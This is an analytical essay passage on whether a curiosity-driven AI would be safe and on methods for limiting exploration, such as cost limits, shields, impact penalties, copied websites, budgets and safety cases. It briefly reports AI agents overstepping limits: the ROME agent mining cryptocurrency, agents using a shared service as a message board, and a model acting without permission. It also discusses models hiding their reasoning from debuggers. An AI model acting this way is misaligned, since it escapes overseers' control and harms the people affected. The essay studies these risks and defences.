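In the interview with Patel, Musk's practical answer is to build "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origin inside the model. He also expects physical experiments to keep AI truthful, because a badly designed rocket explodes. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. He also mentioned physicists who made real discoveries while serving Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. Musk said that people who cannot escape a system will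 do physics within it. That may explain what the physicists did, but in saying it Musk concedes that an honest interest in physics doesn't determine whom a scientist's work will serve.

Zvi suspects Musk would train models against such debuggers, which could teach the models to hide bad reasoning instead of giving it up. He also reports that xAI's former safety team had left by early 2026, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

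### Would people be the most interesting use of resources?

Musk told Patel that Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which is mostly rocks. Patel objected that people might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more identical robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how people develop. Zvi points out that the AI could simply make its robots different from one another. In his view, Musk has to show that humanity is more interesting than the best alternative, not just more interesting than rocks.

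Musk's stronger argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so if an AI could collect the rest, even a mild interest in people might outweigh the loss. But before it could collect sunlight across the solar system, the AI would depend on Earth's land, energy and factories, and it would have to give up far more to spare people.

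Even if keeping people alive took few resources, a curious AI might not protect everyone. An AI interested in humanity in general could learn a great deal from a sample. For example, 10,000 people chosen at random are enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate people, perhaps as crudely as the game SimCity simulates its citizens.

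A curious AI might not pay attention to people. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that undirected curiosity could leave an AI looking for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. He cites evidence that babies are born with a tendency to attend to faces and speech, and he expects that developers would have to build a similar tendency into an AI. Language models may have an advantage because they learn from human writing, but a model can know a lot about people without having any drive to learn more.

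### Does interest lead to care?

Alexander sums up this objection by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. Or it might study both, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. The idea reminded Shin of Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills everyone except five people and tortures them for entertainment.

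When Patel said that humans are not helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that people could have exterminated them but chose to create protected areas instead. But chimpanzees are still endangered, and researchers used them in medical experiments for decades. The people who protect them act partly out of sympathy, and an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no sympathy.

A curious AI might protect people because observers often learn most from a subject they leave alone. A biologist who wants to know how gorillas live in the wild has a good reason not to disturb them. If the gorillas die out, nobody can study them to answer later questions. The option-keeping theorem lends this argument some support, since it implies that many agents have a reason not to destroy things early on.

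However, scientists run experiments because observation alone often cannot show what causes what. An AI that wanted undisturbed subjects would also have a reason not to cure their diseases. An AI that only observed people from a distance would not bring about the age of plenty that Musk said was his aim for xAI.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, but he doesn't accept it as the whole safety strategy. Musk could answer much of this objection by adding a separate concern for people. He seemed to do so when he told Patel that he would instruct xAI's model Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If Grok's successors obeyed, people would be safe more because of the instruction than because of Grok's curiosity.

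Alexander would prefer developers to first make AI that follows orders. They could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to obey. Developers can also practise on order-following systems now, because these systems do useful work. Musk could reply that obedience gives great power to whoever issues the orders, and that nobody will be able to command something vastly more intelligent than humans. The second point also counts against his own plan, because nobody could then correct an AI that had acquired the wrong kind of curiosity.

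### Would the interest last?

Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, and that once they had seen what happened, they went back to other experiments, including drowning rats to see how long they would struggle. A curious AI's interests could shift in the same way, since Schmidhuber says only that its fascination lasts while its understanding is incomplete. The learning-progress formula also implies such a shift, because it rewards an agent only while its predictions are improving.

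A curious AI could lose interest in people as it gets better at predicting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its error in predicting human affairs starts at 1, each year of study removes a tenth of the remaining error, and its reward is the amount removed. It earns 0.1 in the first year but less than 0.01 from the 23rd year onwards. If another subject offers a steady 0.01 a year, the AI stops studying people after 22 years and switches to that subject.

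The outcome is different if people keep changing. If each year's events add 0.02 of new error, the yearly reward falls towards 0.02 and stays there, so the AI never switches. Human culture may well produce that much novelty, and this is probably the best defence of Musk's view. But the AI would then get more reward from an unsettled society than from a contented one. If society began to change more slowly, the AI would have a reason to cause unrest, as long as it could learn from the results.

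Other curiosity rewards don't solve the problem. Visit-count bonuses and information gain would also fade, and raw prediction error could keep an AI interested in noise instead of people.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes Musk as saying that if we live in a simulation, boring simulations "will be truncated", so the most important thing is "don't be boring". People would likewise have to stay interesting to an AI if their survival depended on its curiosity.

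### Byrnes's case against a curiosity drive

Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder. He expects developers to write the reward function of a future general AI by hand and to include a curiosity drive, because reinforcement-learning agents that learn from scratch do badly in complex environments without one. The AI would then sometimes satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. In his example, an AI deciding whether to save someone from a burning house is torn because it would also like to see how people behave when they are on fire.

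He doubts that general intelligence requires sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, since some highly capable people seem to have very little of them. If he is right, an AI without curiosity would fail in ways its developers would notice, whereas one without sympathy might work well until it had the power to do harm. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to write a drive that would reliably make such an AI do what its supervisor wants. My main worry is that developers may get around to fixing a lack of curiosity but not a lack of sympathy.

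Byrnes adds that an AI may need a curiosity drive only early in training, when it knows too little to tell which information is useful. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would look for surprises because it had learned that they help. People do this too when they read a dull book for a project, even though they are more curious about almost anything else. One critic replied that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice changes in its surroundings, such as a fire hose it had overlooked. Byrnes answered that a chess program doesn't need an inborn urge to protect its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad.

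An AI with its curiosity drive switched off would still gather information whenever that served its other goals. The attack on Hugging Face shows how far agents can go with no known curiosity reward. The AI might also keep habits from its curious phase, as Pathak and colleagues' agents did on a new map. The main benefit of switching the drive off would be giving the AI a reason to stop, as one of the agents METR studied had when it deleted its own script.

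Byrnes's argument concerns AI that learns from scratch, and he considers today's language models a poor guide to it. The evidence that developers need to give language models a curiosity drive is weak. Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus was useful but hardly essential, and DeepResearcher did not use one.

### What researchers could test now

Nobody can test Musk's conclusion before a superintelligence exists. But several claims on both sides should also hold for simpler agents, and researchers could test those in simulated worlds with simulated creatures.

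| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces the intended kind of curiosity | Train the agent in varied worlds, then offer it noise, an empty room and a colony of creatures | It prefers the noise, or empties the colony to make it predictable |
| A curious agent takes an interest in societies | Give it equal access to a colony, a set of puzzles and changing weather | It ignores the colony |
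| Interest leads to care | Let it watch, help or injure the creatures, where injuries reveal something new | It injures them more often than an agent without the curiosity reward |
| Interest lasts | Continue until the creatures' behaviour is easy to predict | It leaves, or provokes them |
| An agent needs curiosity only early in training | Switch the reward off at different stages | Its performance falls even when the switch comes late |

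Good results would prove little here too, since a small agent might simply be unable to do anything worse. Researchers could run similar tests on language-model agents by giving them research tasks in which the most informative experiment would hurt simulated participants. These models' training data includes a lot of writing about research ethics, so researchers would need to compare the same model with and without a curiosity reward. They would also need to check whether the model had identified the participants as simulated.

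No such test can compare humanity with the best alternative use of Earth, because only a superintelligence could think of the alternatives.

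## How can exploration be limited without being stopped?

Switching off a curiosity reward late in training would not remove an agent's existing habits or affect exploration that comes from chance or the task itself. Developers who want an agent to keep learning need other limits. They can restrict what it does, penalise its effects on the world, or train it in a setting where mistakes do little harm. OpenAI has also proposed that developers make a written case that a training run is safe before continuing it. Much of the evidence for the formal methods comes from simulated robots and small games, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on the internet.

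### A cost limit beside the reward

Constrained reinforcement learning counts harm separately from reward. At each step t, the agent receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, which might be 1 whenever it damages something and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where d is the highest expected cost that the designers accept. In practice, the training program often subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. This adjustment is useful with a curious agent. Under a fixed penalty, a large enough novelty bonus pays for the damage, but here λ keeps rising until the damage no longer pays.

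OpenAI tested the method in 2019 in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals without hitting obstacles. The agents mostly kept close to the limit, though they earned less task reward than agents that ignored it.

The method is unsuitable when even one mistake is unacceptable. An agent learns which actions are harmful by causing harm, so it needs some accidents during training. The limit, d, also applies to an average. If d allows 0.01 wrongly cancelled bookings per session, an agent that wrongly cancels 10 bookings in 1,000 sessions is within it. Somebody also has to notice the damage before it can count towards the limit, which is difficult when it happens on a stranger's server.

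### Staying near states known to be safe

An agent can avoid most accidents if it only moves a short way beyond what it already knows. Suppose each state s has a safety score g(s), the agent must stay at or above a score of h, and the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance. A new state s′ is then certain to be safe if

g(s) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

With g(s) = 5, L = 2 and h = 1, the agent can safely go up to 2 units away. It measures the score there and works out how much further it can go.

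In 2016, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues tested a statistical version of this rule on a simulated rover exploring maps of Mars. Before each move, the rover also checked that it could get back, so it avoided places that were safe in themselves but had no safe way out. This directly addresses the problem of irreversible mistakes. The rover explores for itself, whereas Mentee leaves exploring to a mentor.

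The rule works on Mars because steepness changes gradually from one place to the next. On a web page, similar actions can have very different effects. The buttons for saving a draft and sending it may be next to each other and look almost the same, but only one sends the message to a stranger. If L has to be large enough to cover such jumps, the safe distance shrinks to almost zero and the agent stays where it is.

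### Shields that block actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule. In 2017, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a way to build one. Designers write the rule in formal logic, for example that a water tank must never overflow or run dry, and supply a simplified model of the environment. The program works out in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and the agent is free to explore all the others.

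If a shield's rule and its model of the environment are correct, the agent cannot break the rule, even during its first attempts. A cost limit does not guarantee this. But nobody has a correct model of the whole web, so a shield there has to rely on a list of forbidden actions or on another program's prediction of what a button does.

*WebGuard* (2025) measured how good those guesses were, using a dataset of actions on web pages, each labelled safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as booking a test drive, are often irreversible and have a substantial effect on the user or the website. The leading language models of the time labelled fewer than 60% of actions correctly and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. If a shield has a 60% chance of catching each high-risk action, independently of the others, it has only an 8% chance of stopping all of the first five that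 an agent tries. Newer models may well do better.

A curiosity reward makes gaps in a shield more dangerous. A blocked action soon stops earning the reward because it always leads to the same refusal. The agent can then find novelty only in actions that the shield allows, so the reward draws it towards any harmful ones that the shield has missed.

### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world, whatever the change is, so it does not require a list of forbidden actions. The main difficulty is measuring change in a way that ignores trivial effects, such as displaced air, but catches lasting ones.

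Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It measures how many states an agent has put out of reach:

d(s) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, s is the current state, and b is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x immediately, smaller if it takes longer, and 0 if it can never get there. Suppose a server has 10 possible states, all immediately reachable, and deleting a folder leaves only 2 of them reachable. The impact is then 8/10 = 0.8.

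The choice of baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world. The agent could therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment removes this incentive.

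Turner and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about keeping options open, proposed attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of n auxiliary goals, often random ones, and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. In a simplified form, the penalty is

P(s, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing.

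Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that finds an administrator's password might raise its average Qᵢ from 0.2 to 0.7. Its penalty would be 0.5, whereas the relative reachability penalty would be zero because no state has become harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation therefore penalises the step that lets novelty-seeking spread, in which the agent acquires something that lets it explore further. It would also penalise access that the task requires.

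The best evidence comes from SafeLife, a game in which careless moves destroy patterns of living cells. Turner and two colleagues reported in 2020 that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for agents to complete their tasks while avoiding many side effects, with a modest loss of performance. But an agent has to learn the values Qᵢ from experience, so its estimates are poor in unfamiliar places, which is also where a novelty bonus is largest.

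### When novelty and impact pull in opposite directions

The psychologist William James thought that curiosity and fear were closely related (Wu, 2015, *Computational Curiosity*). Curiosity drives an animal to explore, and fear turns it away from the risks of the unfamiliar. A novelty bonus and an impact penalty play similar roles in a learning agent, and the balance between them depends on one number, as an invented example shows.

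Suppose the agent has never seen the server without the folder. Deleting the folder would earn a novelty bonus of 0.5 and have a measured impact of 0.8. With a penalty weight of λ, the agent's total reward for the deletion is 0.5 − 0.8λ. If doing nothing earns zero, the penalty deters the agent only when λ is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

Suppose also that the agent's owner sometimes asks it to delete a folder like this one, and that doing so brings a total reward of 0.9 and has the same impact. Finally, suppose the agent sees an unfamiliar link in an email. Clicking it would take the owner off a mailing list, but the agent could still reach every page and file it knows about, so the measured impact is zero.

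| Penalty weight λ | Deleting out of curiosity | Deleting on request | Following the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.625 | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 1.25 | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.50 |

Weights between 0.625 and 1.125 stop the curious deletion and still allow the requested one. If the request were worth only 0.5, no weight would stop one deletion and allow the other, because both would have the same reward and impact.

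A slightly low weight can do permanent damage even though novelty fades. At λ = 0.5, the first deletion gives a net reward of 0.1. If the bonus falls with the square root of the number of visits, a second deletion would give 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05. The agent would therefore delete only one folder out of curiosity, but that folder may be irreplaceable.

Increasing the penalty's weight does not deter the agent from following the link, because the weight multiplies a measurement that misses the change to the mailing list, which the agent does not observe. An auxiliary goal that depended on the subscription would reveal the change, but random goals defined on the agent's observations would not. *WebGuard* can miss similar changes because it labels page navigation as safe. The penalty may also be zero for reading a confidential file, since reading does not change the file.

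### Changing the curiosity reward

Designers can also change how the agent is rewarded for novelty. Wu describes psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that people explore most when stimulation is moderate, because too little bores them and too much drives them away. Most curiosity bonuses keep rising with novelty, but a designer could use one that peaks at moderate novelty, such as i = x(1 − x), where i is the bonus and x is novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderately new page (x = 0.5) would earn a bonus of 0.25, and a very strange one (x = 0.9) only 0.09.

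A curiosity bonus that favors moderately new pages slows an agent's progress toward very strange ones, which gives people time to notice where it is heading. But it may not keep the agent away from those pages for good, because once the agent has studied enough moderately new pages, the strange ones become only moderately new too.

Adding empowerment to information gain, as Mantiuk and colleagues did, makes an agent prefer places where its actions have predictable results. Their agent began to avoid slippery ice as soon as it recognised that it had no control there, but it had to experience the ice first. On a network, an action can be entirely predictable and still harmful; for example, a delete button that always works gives the agent plenty of control.

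These changes affect only agents with a curiosity reward, so they would probably have made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face. Cost limits, shields and impact penalties apply whatever the reason for exploring.

### Training on copied websites

Another approach leaves the agent free to explore but changes where it explores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that an agent that can take real actions should always train on a copy of the website, on a simulated server or in a mode that simulates its actions without carrying them out. It warns that training on a live site is how developers "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." Only the finished product should act on the live system, and a person should have to confirm its risky actions.

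Copies used to take a lot of work. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automated the process:

1. A coding agent that runs on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a website and writes a working copy with its own database.
2. The coding agent opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults and repairs them.
3. A language model invents tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and writes programs that check the answers against the database.
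4. The agent in training attempts the tasks, and only attempts that pass the check go into its training data.

Each copy took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 to make, so the 97 copies Chae and colleagues used for training cost about $350. They tested two small models on 220 tasks on real websites. Training on the copies raised the success rate from 13.2% to 20.5% for one model and from 11.4% to 24.6% for the other. The second model did almost as well (24.1%) after training on existing datasets, though they attribute that to overlap between those datasets and the test. On a separate test with self-hosted sites, without this overlap, the copies gave both models a clear advantage.

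These results weaken the argument that an agent has to practise on the live web to become useful there, but they do not show that the agent becomes safe. The interface that checks the agent's work leaves out payments, authentication and personal data, where mistakes would matter most. Chae and colleagues recommend separate safety tests before any real use.

The copies were also imperfect. The coding agent failed on 39 of 136 websites, and sites built around video or documents were especially hard to reproduce. When four graduate students examined a sample, basic functions worked 90% of the time. The checking programs judged only 76% of tasks correctly, and a wrong judgment can reward an agent for failing. Most of these errors came from databases that changed when the copy restarted, and Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the checking programs can fix them.

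### Permissions and budgets

Every limit on the setting takes something away from what the agent can learn.

| Limit | Cost in learning and realism | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | The agent sees only what somebody saved, and nothing changes | It attacks the server that stores the pages |
| Copied websites | Some functions are missing or faulty | It learns habits that suit only the copy |
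| Read-only live web | It gets no practice at sending or changing anything | It follows a link that changes something |
| Staged permissions | It learns later skills only after approval | New behaviour appears only at the next stage |
| Budgets | It may stop just before a rare discovery | Its first action is the harmful one |

The risk with recorded pages is more than theoretical, since OpenAI's agents used a shared internal service as a message board. OpenAI now recommends attacking every service a model could touch in training, including stores of web pages, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

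Staged permissions move an agent from a simulator to the open web in steps, with a test before each step. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a system at OpenAI, where models start in closed research environments, then go to employees and finally to customers, and each move requires a safety review. These reviews led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports described in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model tended to continue without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. This is a form of unwanted exploration, and the staged system caught it before the model reached customers.

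A budget limits exploration by capping the agent's working time, its computing power or the total novelty bonus it can earn. In the earlier example, the agent earned 1.0 for every new page on an endless network and never returned to work. If its total novelty bonus were capped at 100, it would go back to its task after 100 pages. An agent with a finite budget is no longer guaranteed to find the best behaviour eventually, but that is a reasonable sacrifice given what the guarantee entails.

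An exploration budget counts harmless and dangerous pages alike, so it works best where each action carries a small risk. If agents share what they find, the budget has to cover the whole group, because 1,200 agents with 100 pages each can together explore up to 120,000 pages. If an agent keeps its memory between sessions, a budget that resets each morning limits only how fast the agent explores.

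### Experiments with language-model agents

Few published experiments test safe exploration directly in language-model agents, and fewer still combine a curiosity reward with a live network. Internet Explorer came close, but it could only send search queries. Chae and colleagues rewarded completed tasks and used no novelty bonus.

Meanwhile, researchers are training agents to explore more. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats exploration as a skill that can be measured and improved, so that agents can learn the rules and tools of unfamiliar surroundings. It did not deploy agents on real systems. The paper warns that agents that are better at discovering tools might also act in unexpected ways, and it recommends controlled permissions, restricted environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions. These recommendations are sensible, but someone still needs to test how much of the improvement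 in exploration remains under such limits.

Some evidence suggests that training an agent to be careful can have lasting effects. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the improvement in safety remained. The paper covers ordinary mistakes as well as refusals. An agent that refuses to dispatch firefighters, for example, may be making the least safe choice available. The result is encouraging compared with the losses that Shao and colleagues found in self-evolving agents, but the later training rewarded helpfulness, and a reward for novelty might erode caution faster.

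### What developers have adopted

After the ROME agent mined cryptocurrency, its developers responded by creating training examples in which hidden hazards are handled safely. *Let It Flow* describes a system that plants these hazards in the instructions, code or tools of ordinary tasks. In one type of task, an agent editing code can finish more easily by changing protected system files. The examples cover harmful actions, overstepped limits and dishonest reporting. The description of the data includes no measurement of its effect, and an exploring agent may find hazards that nobody thought to include.

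OpenAI has changed the training environment instead. It now thinks frontier models, the most capable ones, should train with "no live internet access", given the state of alignment research and internet security. Developers also monitor agents' behaviour and use barriers to contain failures that other measures miss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that stricter training environments had caused significant costs and delays to research, and OpenAI says its new requirements also slow releases.

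On 28 September, OpenAI called for safety cases during training. A safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, is an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only after a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability.

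In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 reports that a colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a newly discovered weakness might invalidate the case, a plan to pause the affected runs takes effect. The guidelines also tell developers to use agents to find and repair faulty training tasks. Repairing tasks may limit unwanted exploration more than the safety case and its review do, since unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board.

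It is hard to make a safety case for an exploring agent because the argument has to cover places the agent has not yet been. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence, so the case has to rest mainly on what the agent can reach. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. Zvi thinks the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but that it might not be enough.

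Outsiders will check some of these arguments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models during training and internal use. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

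By 1 December, OpenAI had also proposed that every developer show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability thresholds. It did not specify who would enforce this. The company would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also gives little indication of what a model will try when it has tools and a task it cannot solve.
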